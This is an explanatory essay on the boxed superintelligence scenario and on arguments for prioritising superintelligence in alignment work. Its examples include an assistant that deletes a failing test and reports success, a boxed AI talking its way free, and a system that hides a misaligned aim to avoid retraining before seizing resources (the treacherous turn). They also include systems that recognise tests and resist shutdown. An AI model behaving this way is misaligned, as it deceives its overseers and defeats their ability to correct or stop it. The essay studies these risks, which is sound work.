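# Why some AI alignment researchers focus on superintelligence

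## What is the scenario, and where does it come from?

AI alignment is the branch of AI research that tries to make AI systems pursue what their developers or humanity intend, and not merely appear to. Researchers disagree about which systems to plan for. Some study the chatbots and coding agents people already use. Others plan mainly for superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in virtually all domains of interest, and many of them have a particular scenario in mind for how it would arrive.

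In that story, a company finishes training a system that can do about the full range of intellectual work its own staff do. The company keeps the system internal and runs thousands of copies in its data centre, behind its own access controls, to develop the next system. The copies find better training methods, and the next system is a better researcher than they were, so it takes over the work. Some months later, the company has a system that outperforms every human expert, while the public is still using a product from the previous spring.

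In the story, a system becomes superintelligent, it does so while its developer still keeps it confined, and it gets there quickly through a loop of self-improvement. Each of these three claims could be true without the others. Superintelligence might arrive over fifteen years of ordinary product releases, with the public using each version while engineers built the next. A self-improvement loop might run fast for a few months and then stall at a system somewhat better than its makers at programming and no better at anything else. Or a developer might keep a system locked up for a decade and improve it slowly, by human effort.

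Each claim affects a different part of alignment work. How capable the system becomes determines what an alignment method has to withstand. Its location determines who can notice it going wrong, and whether anyone outside the company has had practice with it. The pace of progress determines how long people have to fix the problems they find. So a critic who shows that progress will be gradual has answered the claim about pace, but may not have answered the claim about superintelligence.

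### The terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work people do, at about their level. For example, an AGI could both draft a contract and debug a payroll system about as well as a competent professional. Superintelligence is AI well beyond that level. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) reports that experts' definitions range from AI better than the brightest human minds in every domain to AI better than all of humanity combined.

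The standard definition comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book, quoted in Wikipedia's *Superintelligence*. A superintelligence "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". A chess program doesn't qualify, however well it plays, because chess is only one domain. Much impressive recent AI doesn't qualify either. In April 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview sped up some model-training code about 52-fold, while a skilled human researcher needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold gain. But the model was still worse than people at choosing what to work on, according to Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself*. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Superintelligent* adds a qualification for tasks where performance has a limit. No superintelligence can beat a careful human at tic-tac-toe, so it only has to play that game perfectly.

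Bostrom distinguished three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster. *From HLAI to Superintelligence* quotes his example of an emulated brain running at ten thousand times the biological rate, which could write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon because four hours at that rate amount to about four and a half years of thinking. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together, and does best on problems that divide into parallel parts. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter, illustrates the difference with an internet search for a single fact. A person running at ten times normal speed finds it in a tenth of the time, whereas ten people searching together find it only a bit sooner than one would. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans cannot do in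 practice, much as humans can do things that no other animal can. Bostrom thought that each form could eventually produce the others, so a data centre full of fast researchers of human quality might in time design a quality superintelligence.

The clause about appearances in the definition of alignment covers cases such as a programmer asking a coding assistant to make a failing test pass. An aligned assistant repairs the program, but a misaligned one may delete the test and report success. The programmer cannot tell from the report alone which has happened.

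A boxed system runs on its developer's own computers and has restricted contact with the outside world. For example, staff may be able to query a model through an internal tool, but the model cannot connect to the internet. Boxing comes in degrees. In internal deployment, a developer uses a system for its own work before releasing it or instead of releasing it. This usually gives the system access to source code, computing power and staff it can write to. A system that does a company's research therefore has far more to work with than an isolated one that only answers typed questions.

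Recursive self-improvement is AI designing better AI, which designs better AI in turn. When this happens fast enough to compress years of AI progress into months or less, it is an intelligence explosion. In a small trial described in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer (2026) used an ordinary user's account to ask an AI to train as large a language model as it could from scratch. The AI did so without further help and made improvements when asked. But the new model was far weaker than the AI that had built it, so this was not recursive self-improvement, which requires each system to build one better than itself.

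Takeoff is the period between roughly human-level AI (AGI) and superintelligence. If a company had AGI in January and superintelligence in June, takeoff would have lasted five months. If the first AGI appeared in 2030 and the first superintelligence in 2045, it would have lasted fifteen years, whether or not a feedback loop drove the progress.

### From Good to Bostrom

The worry is about as old as the computer. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early arguments, quotes Alan Turing's 1951 prediction that thinking machines would soon outstrip "our feeble powers" and that people should expect them to take control. I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Turing on wartime code-breaking, described how machines might advance that far in a 1959 lecture at IBM, pointing out that people could use a capable enough machine to design a better one. Good thought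 the result might be a utopia or the end of the human race, and wanted the machines to have the aim of serving people.

The most widely cited version of the scenario is in Good's 1965 paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines, and Good argues that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind. He concludes that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

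People who quote the passage nearly always drop that condition, as Gizmodo points out, along with the paper's opening sentence, in which Good recommended building such a machine early because he thought human survival depended on it. The condition is also odd, because it relies on the machine to solve the problem of controlling it. Conitzer similarly objects to current plans to hand alignment research over to AI, because building that AI is the last alignment work humans will do, and nobody else will be there to correct it. Good's premises also do not support the word "unquestionably". A machine might design a better one but find each further improvement harder than the last, in which case the sequence could peter out. Good also thought the machine was more likely than not to exist before 2000.

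Good's argument includes the superintelligence and the loop, but the box comes from a later dispute over whether confinement would work. K. Eric Drexler, known for his work on nanotechnology, had suggested that people could safely use the results of superhuman machines by physically confining them or binding them with rules. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, rejected both methods in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), a paper for a symposium co-sponsored by NASA. He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house with a narrow data link to masters who think a million times more slowly. Within a few years of their own time, the prisoner would think of "helpful advice" that would also set them free. Three years for the prisoner would be about a minute and a half for the masters. Vinge also argued that rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine less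 capable, so competition would favour builders who left them out. He thought laws against the technology would only ensure that somebody else got it first.

Vinge thought Good had described runaway machine intelligence but not its disturbing consequence, which was that such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. The prisoner in the house illustrated only the milder form, an ordinary mind sped up, which Vinge called "weak superhumanity". "Strong superhumanity" would differ in kind. Vinge illustrated the difference with a dog's mind running very fast, which might go on for a thousand years without reaching one human insight. Bostrom's distinction between speed and quality superintelligence is much the same.

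Vinge was more careful than Good about dates and about how the idea might fail. Vinge's paper listed AI as one of four routes, along with computer networks, close links between people and machines, and improvements to human biology. If the event was never going to happen, Vinge expected hardware progress to level off early in the twenty-first century because nobody could automate the increasingly complex design work. Otherwise, Vinge would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030.

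Yudkowsky, who later became the scenario's best-known advocate, at first tried to bring it about. *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 2000) set out the technologies and efforts needed to reach smarter-than-human intelligence through a "seed AI". LessWrong's *Seed AI* defines the term as an AGI that improves itself by repeatedly rewriting its own source code without human help. It might start with very little intelligence and eventually pass the human level. Yudkowsky's emphasis then moved to safety. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) treated a single seed AI and a very rapid takeoff as the default case designers should prepare for.

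Much later argument depends on this reasoning, which Yudkowsky explained by comparing the design of safe AI to building a toll bridge. A conservative revenue forecast assumes half the expected traffic, while a conservative engineering plan assumes ten times the traffic, most of it fifteen-ton trucks. Similarly, a cautious futurist will predict a takeoff of months or years and suppose that somebody can shut down the first version. A cautious designer of safe AI should assume that takeoff will last weeks or hours and that an unrecoverable error will leave no second attempt. Yudkowsky also considered the stakes. An AI that runs a city's traffic could put a few million lives at risk, and a superintelligence could put billions at risk, so by strict arithmetic a 0.1% chance of the superintelligence deserves as much weight as the certainty of the traffic controller. He did not endorse the strict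 arithmetic, but he kept the qualitative point that higher stakes justify giving more weight to a less likely outcome.

This argument is about safety margins, and it would hold even if rapid takeoff were improbable. Yudkowsky also forecast that rapid takeoff was the most likely outcome. Evidence that AI will improve gradually counts heavily against that forecast but much less against the safety margin, since an engineer can design for fifteen-ton trucks without expecting many. Margins do make the design problem harder, and Yudkowsky granted that a designer can add pessimistic assumptions until the problem has no solution.

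The economist Robin Hanson was an early and persistent opponent of the forecast. Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013) debated it at book length in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* ("foom" is slang for the sudden jump). Bostrom's *Superintelligence* followed in 2014 and reached a much wider public, with translations into many languages. Bostrom separated the question of when AGI will arrive from the question of how soon superintelligence will follow, which people often conflate. He argued that AGI might be years or centuries away, but that once it existed, superintelligence would follow surprisingly quickly and would be hard to restrain. Part of his case rested on hardware. According to the reading-group guide, electronic components run about ten million times faster than neurons and can exchange signals about two million times faster. Developers can also copy and edit software at will. These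 advantages are good reasons to think that minds far above the human level are possible, but a poor guide to how many months or decades a particular AGI would take to reach that level.

### The basement and the data centre

People now use the same name for two quite different scenarios. Steven Byrnes's *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) calls the older one "brain in a box in a basement", the kind of scenario that Yudkowsky and others commonly discussed ten or twenty years earlier. In it, a small team writes a program that improves itself from unimpressive to superintelligent in days, weeks or perhaps months, using very little computing power. Byrnes still finds this broadly plausible because someone may yet discover a more brain-like kind of AI, but he acknowledges that most alignment researchers now think it extremely unlikely or already refuted.

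The newer version of the scenario is set in a large company in 2026. By May of that year, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic's agents ran experiments and handed hours of work to other agents, while people still chose the problems and decided which results to trust. Anthropic wrote "We are not there yet" about a system that designs its own successor unaided, but thought it might come soon. Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark on a future in which each version of Claude builds the next without human involvement. OpenAI published a warning about recursive self-improvement in December 2025.

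Moving the scenario from a basement to a laboratory changes all three claims. A seed AI edits itself, whereas a laboratory's system helps train a separate successor, which takes a lot of hardware and leaves a series of weaker models for researchers to study. The box is no longer one machine that nobody else knows about but a data centre with a large staff, and the system inside has legitimate access to the company's code. Finally, self-improvement no longer starts suddenly. Anthropic describes three possible futures, in which progress stalls, AI does most of the development work while people keep choosing the direction, or AI does all of it, including choosing the direction. The full scenario requires the third future, or a version of the second so fast that people direct the work in name only.

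People who agree on the laboratory setting may still disagree about what would come out of it. In October 2026, Conitzer took part in a working group that tried to list the conditions under which starting recursive self-improvement would make sense. The proposals ranged from fixing security holes in software to making sure that the resulting AI did not send probes across the universe. Conitzer thought the members had different outcomes in mind. Some imagined a stronger version of present AI that would easily prove theorems and break into computers but stay mostly in the digital world. Others imagined AI that runs factories and robots for reasons people could still follow. In the most extreme case, the AI would think in concepts that people cannot grasp, and asking for their views would be like asking a dog whether the family should move to Japan or Turkey. Anthropic's essay seems to predict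 something near the mild end, at least at first, since it notes that no amount of intelligence can immediately reveal what a drug does over decades of use. All of these outcomes could follow from rapid self-improvement in a laboratory, but they pose very different alignment problems.

### Who works from it now

Conitzer recalls that the guests at a 2017 meeting at Asilomar in California fell into three groups: people from the technology industry, academic AI researchers and futurists. A woman sat down at the table and began by asking, "So when do you think the intelligence explosion will happen?" The academics disliked such talk. Their field had gone through "AI winters", periods when it lost credibility because earlier researchers had promised too much, and they had learned to value rigorous results over predictions.

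Nine years later, recursive self-improvement was more or less the main subject of the October 2026 event, organised by the safety nonprofit FAR.AI, and Conitzer could no longer sort the guests so neatly. Academics were still somewhat more cautious about the future. But AI could already do so much that discussing the subject required far less speculation, and researchers struggled to name a concrete task that AI would not soon be able to do. Start-ups, including one named Recursive, had begun to pursue recursive self-improvement openly. Two meetings are weak evidence about a whole profession, and guests of a safety organisation are more likely than most researchers to take the danger seriously. Still, Conitzer was one of the sceptical academics at the first meeting and wrote a paper on the subject after the second.

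Amadori and colleagues sort expert opinion into three camps. The extinction camp expects superintelligence soon and thinks humanity will lose control of it. The dominance camp expects a similar technical course, with automated AI research speeding up progress, but believes the developers will keep control and gain overwhelming power over everyone else. The replacement camp expects AI to take over much human work more slowly, without upending the economic and political order. Yudkowsky belongs to the extinction camp, but a researcher can plan for superintelligence without sharing his pessimism. OpenAI's Superalignment project, for example, aimed to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years and said it was optimistic.

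Members of the replacement camp see little value in the scenario, and some critics doubt that there is a single scenario to discuss. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, an essay from the company Mechanize, complain that the AI safety community has no standard argument and no single text for opponents to answer. That is a fair description of the literature. Good wanted the machine built early, Vinge thought it could not be confined, and the seed AI described in 2001 needed neither a large company nor human-level ability to begin improving itself.

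## Why would a system become superintelligent while still boxed?

Vinge's prisoner was already superhuman when it was confined, but in the laboratory scenario the developer confines a system of roughly human ability, which becomes superintelligent while still boxed. AI companies earn money by selling access to their models, and a human-level system would sell very well, so one might expect the public to have it long before anything stronger existed.

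### From testing to internal use

The older explanation is that a careful developer tests a system before letting it out, and the system could become superintelligent during the tests. Suppose a team allows three months for testing, and the system goes from human level to superintelligence in three weeks. It would then be superintelligent with most of the tests still to run, even though nobody had been reckless. The takeoff Yudkowsky had in mind in 2001 was fast enough to fit within almost any testing period.

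This explanation suits a seed AI better than a modern language model. The makers of a seed AI could hardly test it without letting it improve. A language model gets most of its ability from training, which ends before the final tests begin, so a year of testing would not make it more capable. The company would get a more capable system only if someone used the model to help build its successor.

Companies now do this routinely. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that its staff used Claude Opus 4.6 heavily for coding, generating data and other multistep tasks that the model does on its own. Testing a model has also begun to overlap with using it. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that during prerelease testing, the new models helped the company's engineers complete software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible.

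The most obvious reason for a company to use its best model internally before releasing it is research. If the model speeds up work on the next one, each week of early use helps, and computing power that would have served customers can run experiments instead. Secrecy is another reason, because competitors can train on the output of a released model but not on that of a model kept inside the company. According to 张 in *我们距离RSI还有多远？*, a Chinese report on a discussion among three AI researchers, OpenAI co-founder John Schulman has complained that so many developers of open models train on Claude's output that their models all write like Claude.

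A company may also withhold a model for safety reasons. Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability* reports that Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave it only to a closed network of partners, amid concern about how well it could find and exploit software vulnerabilities. Withholding a model protects the public, but the company can still use it to work on its own code, where the model can do most to shape its successor.

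### What Anthropic has disclosed

In February, Anthropic's most capable model, Opus 4.6, was also the one its staff used most, and customers could use it too. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers an unreleased system called "Model 2". Staff use it and Mythos 5 "heavily", according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic told Axios that Model 2 is one of many exploratory models it routinely trains and evaluates but does not intend to release.

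Model 2's lead was modest. According to passages quoted in the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary *Anthropic Risk Report*, it is "somewhat more capable than Mythos 5" and noticeably better for internal work, but Anthropic did not see a jump as large as the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. Another internal system, Model 1, is broadly similar to Mythos Preview and Mythos 5. On 1 September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its next release described Mythos 5.1 as the company's "latest and most capable" model. If that comparison included Model 2, the internal lead had disappeared within three weeks of becoming public, but Anthropic may have been counting only the models it releases.

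So the practice the scenario relies on is real, though the gap it has produced at Anthropic looks small. Outsiders depend on Anthropic for this information, and the company redacted parts of the public version of its April risk report. Other developers' unreleased models could be further ahead or not ahead at all.

Anthropic now treats internal use as the more dangerous setting for misalignment. It argues in the August report that customers' use is less likely than its own to lead to catastrophic harm, at least from misalignment that it already knows about or that appears only in particular contexts. The company also reviews models before deploying them internally. This differs considerably from the idea that a system becomes dangerous when it is released to customers.

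### What the assumption does in the argument

Researchers who assume that a system is boxed are giving its developer the benefit of the doubt. A natural objection to any story of AI disaster is that no sensible company would connect an untested system to the outside world, and these researchers accept that for the sake of argument, without having to believe that every developer will be so careful. If a system is dangerous even when its developer confines it, tests it and takes its time over release, it is also dangerous at a company that skips these precautions.

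Scenarios with a boxed superintelligence usually assume a developer more competent than Anthropic was when it developed Mythos Preview. During that work, the company found errors in its own training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. It did not think the errors posed significant safety risks with a model of that ability, but wrote that the standard of rigour they reflected "would be insufficient for more capable future models".

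This argument is sound for containment but weaker for everything else, because a developer that withholds its intermediate systems also stops other people from learning about them. Suppose a company releases a human-level system. Banks discover how criminals use it for fraud, hospitals discover which of its advice is bad, and outside researchers publish papers on its failures. Some of these problems will have remedies by the time a stronger system arrives. In the boxed scenario, these groups have seen nothing newer than the developer's last release, and the next system they encounter may be a superintelligence.

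Releasing a model leads to corrections. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with safeguards that it knew would block some harmless requests. By September, it had adjusted them for Fable 5.1 to block fewer. This is a very small example, but far fewer people can complain about a model with no customers. A careless developer that releases each version immediately might, in this one respect, leave the world better prepared than a careful one. So the careless case may not always be at least as bad as the careful one. That depends on how much people can learn from weaker systems that still applies to a superintelligence.

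The faster a boxed system improves, the more intermediate systems the public misses. As a hypothetical example, suppose a company releases each level of capability six months after reaching it internally. One measure of capability is the length of the software tasks a system can finish. If that length doubles every six months, the boxed system can finish tasks twice as long as the public system can. If it doubles every month, the boxed system is six doublings ahead and can finish tasks 64 times as long. In general, the ratio is 2^(L/D), where L is the release lag and D is the doubling time. When the public system can finish a day's work, the boxed system can finish two days' work in the slow case and about three months' work in the fast one, even though the company waits six months to release in both cases.

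A real lag can replace the invented one. Anthropic made a model of the same class as Mythos Preview available to everyone nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview, according to its *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Over nine weeks, a measure that doubles every six months puts the boxed system only about 1.3 times ahead, and one that doubles monthly puts it about 4 times ahead. For the system to be 64 times ahead, the measure would have to double every ten or eleven days. The true lag was somewhat longer, since Anthropic had Mythos Preview before announcing it, but partners also had access during those nine weeks.

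A system that can finish tasks 64 times as long isn't necessarily superintelligent, since it may still be poor at judging which tasks are worth doing. The scenario depends on how the lag before public release compares with the length of takeoff. If takeoff lasts five months and the lag is six, the company has a superintelligence before the public has an AGI. If takeoff lasts fifteen years, the same lag only means that the public gets each intermediate system six months late.

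### Could a system learn enough inside a data centre?

The argument so far assumes that a system can become superintelligent with little contact with the outside world. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and earlier led alignment work at OpenAI, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) in November 2026, in *Paul Christiano*, that even a system trained entirely inside a data centre could have abilities that left humans very little chance of competing with it or controlling it. Such a system could know nothing about plumbing and still outmatch people at the skills that would decide a contest with them. Christiano also expects a superintelligence to be good at learning from real-world experience, which would let it fill many of the gaps in its training.

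Christiano's short-term worry is that companies are automating AI development itself, which could rapidly increase the quantity and quality of the labour that goes into it. He puts the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if nobody slows down. He also thinks a finished system would not be safe in a data centre while its developer decides what to do, because security at the leading laboratories is too weak. A developer that delayed deployment for safety reasons might well lose the system, or the techniques for building it, to thieves, and someone else would then have superintelligence. Mowshowitz (2026) remarks in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* that, apart from the timing, Christiano might have said something close to this in 2016.

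Games provide the clearest examples of a system learning inside a computer. AlphaGo Zero started with no knowledge of Go and was playing at a superhuman level three days later. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to argue that AI need not stop at human ability. AlphaGo Zero's successor, AlphaZero, mastered chess in four hours of training, according to Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*. A program can play an enormous number of practice games in the time a person takes to play one. But a simulated game of chess is a real game because the rules define chess completely, and most work has no such complete set of rules.

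Walking is an intermediate case. The robotics company Figure trained a simulated robot to walk, collecting years' worth of practice in a few hours, and the trained model then worked on a physical robot without changes. Timothy B. Lee (2026), in *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities*, cites this as a success but says the method works less well for many other tasks. Engineers call the difference between performance in simulation and in the real world the sim-to-real gap. Lee thinks similar gaps help explain why AI has changed programming and mathematics much more than law, architecture or sales.

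*The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) argues against the boxed scenario on the grounds that AI systems become good at what they get to practise. For most jobs, companies have plenty of writing about the work but few records of anyone doing it, so training on that writing is like training a chess program on commentary instead of games. Programming is the main exception, because the text of a program is the work itself. Learning more from each example would not help where there are no examples. Simulation would not help much either, because a system that does not yet understand a task cannot tell whether its simulation is any good.

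Some of the missing information may not exist until a system is deployed. Customers reveal what they want by what they buy, and an isolated system cannot deduce choices that nobody has made yet. Reed compares such a system to himself preparing for Twilight Imperium, a twelve-hour board game. He spends weeks planning a strategy alone, and it bears little resemblance to the game that follows with other players. The essay's title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. An isolated AI would improve its test scores and mistake this for becoming superintelligent. Reed points out that human maintainers of software projects would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a programming benchmark.

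That last example is strong because it comes from programming, where practice material is most plentiful. But showing that a score can overstate a skill doesn't show that the skill will stop growing.

Tom Davidson answers the data objection in *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (Forethought, 2026). He agrees that trained networks transfer badly between tasks, since a network that has learned chess is no use at Go. But the learning algorithm transfers very well. AlphaZero used the same one for both games, and the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, was developed for text but also works for images and sound. So the boxed system has to discover a way of learning that needs no more examples than a person does, rather than learn every job in advance. It could then learn the jobs themselves from a few months of contact with the world.

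Reed anticipated something like this, and doubts that researchers in a data centre could tell a better learning algorithm from a worse one without testing them on varied real problems. Davidson answers that they would have some real problems to use. The system's main job, AI research, is a real task that the company can observe directly. An AI company also negotiates contracts, hires people, buys electricity and deals with complaints, and a system in internal deployment could practise on all of these. It would still have no experience of designing military drones or winning an election, two of Reed's examples.

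Much of this disagreement is about when the system becomes superintelligent. Davidson expects AI to improve very rapidly at AI research inside the data centre, while its abilities at economic tasks far removed from that research may grow much more slowly. It would then learn thousands of particular jobs during broad deployment. On that account, the boxed system would be far better than people at designing AI but might be mediocre at running a factory. Only after it got out would it greatly exceed the best humans in virtually all domains and so become a superintelligence in the full sense. Reed is therefore probably right that isolation limits the breadth of what a boxed system can do. But he has not shown that the limit would last long once isolation ended, or that a system superhuman at programming, mathematics and AI research would be easy to control in the meantime.

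Better evidence is hard to get. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI risk, asks in Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* how well training on games, simulations and internal deployment transfers to messier tasks, from booking flights to making money and avoiding being shut down. Outsiders can't test this without knowing what a model was trained on, which companies don't tell them. Davidson and a colleague make a similar complaint in Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026) and argue for making the companies' data public. Some people who build models take the possibility of poor transfer seriously. 张 reports that when Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, was asked for the most likely reason there might have been no intelligence explosion by 2036, he answered that AI might excel on every benchmark and still never cross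 from simulation to reality.

### Isolation and usefulness

The internal deployment that gives a system practice also weakens the box around it. A system with no network access, no tools and a single person reading its answers is about as isolated as a useful system can be, but it is poorly equipped to do the work of a research department. Everything the company adds to make it better at that work also gives it more ways to affect things outside the box.

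Some researchers have proposed giving up much of a system's usefulness to keep it confined. The computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote in 2019 that if superintelligence were known to be only a decade away, developers should build an "oracle", a system that answers questions under tight restrictions and has no internet access. An oracle needs less contact with the world than an agent, so confining it sacrifices less of its usefulness. It still affects the world, because people act on its answers.

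Bostrom therefore recommended confinement only as a supplement to alignment. A box limits what a system can do without changing what it is trying to do, and those limits become less dependable as the system becomes more capable. A developer that never opens the box also gets little of the benefit it built the system for. To open it, the developer needs some reason to trust the system other than its good behaviour inside, since a misaligned system might stop behaving well once it is out. Confinement can give researchers more time to work on alignment, but only a little in this scenario because the takeoff is short.

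An isolated system might still be able to improve itself rapidly, since most of what AI research requires is already in the data centre. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, by Alan Chan and others, recommends that policymakers require AI research to be done in secure and isolated environments, such as networks with no outside connection, which suggests that companies don't already work this way.

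Developers connect their systems to the internet, software tools and paying customers early on. Anthropic released new versions of its Fable models on 9 June, 1 September and 9 November 2026. Reed quotes the researcher Herbie Bradley, who warns against treating a laboratory as a sealed box in which AI can improve "with no outside dependencies". Critics can fairly say that no major developer works the way the boxed superintelligence scenario assumes.

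This objection weakens the case for danger less than it weakens the idea that superintelligence would take the world by surprise. Connecting a system that people couldn't control in a box wouldn't make it controllable, since it would keep the same abilities and gain more ways to use them. But if companies keep releasing models every few weeks, and if Reed is right that they must do so to keep improving them, the public will see the intermediate systems unless progress becomes very fast. If capability doubled every ten days, for example, it would double seven times in the ten weeks between two releases, and the public would go from one model to another 128 times as capable on the chosen measure.

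## Why treat superintelligence as the case alignment must solve?

A researcher could accept the whole boxed scenario and still spend a career on today's coding agents, hoping that alignment methods will improve as the systems do. People who plan for superintelligence think it is unsafe to rely on this hope, or that plenty of others already work this way. They give several reasons, and refuting one may not refute the others.

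### A failure that nobody can correct

Most technology becomes reliable because people fix what goes wrong. If a new toaster catches fire, its maker redesigns it. Yudkowsky (2022) argued in *AGI Ruin* that alignment lacks this advantage on the first really dangerous attempt, because failing then is fatal. This "first critical try" is the first time people run a system they could not stop if it proved misaligned.

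Yudkowsky (2026), in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, compares aligning superintelligence to launching spacecraft. NASA's engineers knew that nobody could repair the Viking 1 lander by hand once it was on Mars, so they built it to accept software updates by radio. In November 1982 they sent an update to protect its ageing battery. The update overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, and the lander never received another. NASA also lost contact with the Mars Observer, an $813 million probe, three days before it was due to enter orbit. The best guess is that fuel vapours leaked past a valve, collected in the pipes and exploded when the engine restarted. The vapours would have built up over eleven months of weightlessness, which tests on Earth could not reproduce.

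The argument depends on four premises: at some point an AI system will be able to defeat any attempt to stop it; everything people have learned about alignment by then will come from systems that people could stop; this difference will affect how the system behaves; and a bad enough failure will leave nobody able to learn from it. Bensinger and colleagues, writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, add that many of the relevant problems do not naturally appear in systems too weak to be dangerous.

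In *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2024) distinguishes how bad a failure would be from how likely it is. A person who sips from a new bottle of water is making a critical try at not being poisoned, but nobody worries because poison is so unlikely. People also sometimes get a complex thing right the first time, as they did when they landed on the moon after practising in safer conditions that were similar enough to the real ones. So irreversibility makes a mistake worse, but it takes a further argument to show that a mistake is likely.

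Carlsmith also asks whether a critical try has to happen. One AI system might be able to take over alone, or several might by coordinating. Many systems might also disempower people by seizing power without a common plan. He thinks people should try to prevent any single system from ever being able to take over, by keeping the rest of the world strong enough to resist it. Preventing a coordinated takeover seems harder to him, since people would probably need other powerful AIs to keep the first one in check. The boxed scenario is a bad case on this account, because rapid improvement inside one company could let a single system outgrow everyone else's defences.

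Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, made the one-chance argument to a wide public in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025), a review of the book, objects that they never explain why they expect a clean break between AI weak enough to study safely and AI too strong to recall. If capability grows in small steps, each generation could help to align the next. One reply, in the discussion of *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, is that the gap lies between failures people can observe and failures that kill the observer, and that it exists even if AI crosses it gradually. Yudkowsky gives the example of the German army in 1940, which came through the Ardennes one battalion after another. France could watch this continuous process but had no time to rebuild its fortifications. Clara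 Collier and Max Harms have argued over whether the book's case needs a rapid takeoff.

The reply is right that small steps do not remove the threshold, but they affect how much people know when they reach it. If the first unstoppable system is only slightly more capable than the last stoppable one, people should learn a good deal about the stronger system by testing the weaker one. The researcher Sam Marks, commenting on Yudkowsky's essay, says the chance of catastrophe depends on how long people have with weaker systems, how well they use the time and how closely those systems resemble the later ones. Marks calls this a disagreement about quantities, which the essay does not settle.

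Yudkowsky grants that space probes succeed more often than not, so the comparison with spacecraft doesn't explain why he is much more pessimistic about AI. He is more pessimistic partly because he thinks AI developers understand their systems far less well than NASA understood chemistry, and partly because of an argument that an AI would behave differently once it could win.

### Why good behaviour might not last

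Suppose training leaves a research system with an aim its developer did not intend, such as controlling as much computing power as possible. The system can predict that the developer would retrain it if this aim were discovered. While the system is weak, honest work serves the aim best because it avoids retraining. Testers see an excellent record and give the system more access and responsibility. Eventually it becomes strong enough to take the computing power and keep it, and the same aim that led it to work honestly now leads it to do so.

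This is the treacherous turn, in which a misaligned system behaves well while it is weak and stops once it is strong enough to succeed. Yudkowsky compares relying on the early good behavior to lending someone ten dollars to find out whether to trust them with a billion, since a thief who can think ahead will repay the ten dollars.

This could make a safety test much less informative. Suppose, for illustration, that half of all candidate systems are misaligned and that aligned systems pass the test 99% of the time. If misaligned systems pass only 10% of the time, a system that passes has about a 9% chance of being misaligned. If they recognise the test and pass 90% of the time, that chance rises to about 48%, barely below the 50% chance before testing.

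In *A central AI alignment problem*, Soares (2022) describes another way good behaviour could end, without prior deception. He imagines a team called OpenMind that trains AI systems in video games and simulations. The team teaches a system to let certain characters remove it from a game, to avoid strip-mining the landscape in Minecraft and to answer moral questions correctly. This works, and the team concludes that alignment was easy. Then the system's abilities generalise far beyond its training, to fields such as physics and bioengineering. Its habit of accepting shutdown does not generalise with them, and the system starts avoiding shutdown because it can pursue almost any goal better while running. Soares calls this the "sharp left turn".

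The argument depends on the claim that feedback pushes a system more strongly towards accurate reasoning than towards its developer's goals. Accurate reasoning is useful in every field, so many kinds of training reward it, and errors have bad consequences in the world. Soares's main illustration is human evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left more descendants, and it produced hunger and sexual desire, which helped them reproduce at the time. When their descendants became able to reason about reproduction, they did not adopt it as their goal, and they invented condoms. Soares adds that the turn does not require recursive self-improvement, since humans outstripped the other animals without being able to redesign their own brains.

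Critics have attacked the comparison with evolution. Kraus points out that no engineer was there to pause natural selection, check its progress and change the test. According to Byrnes's *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, Quintin Pope objects that humans pulled ahead of other animals because they could pass on ideas far faster. Language models already absorb human ideas in bulk, so Pope expects no comparable jump from them.

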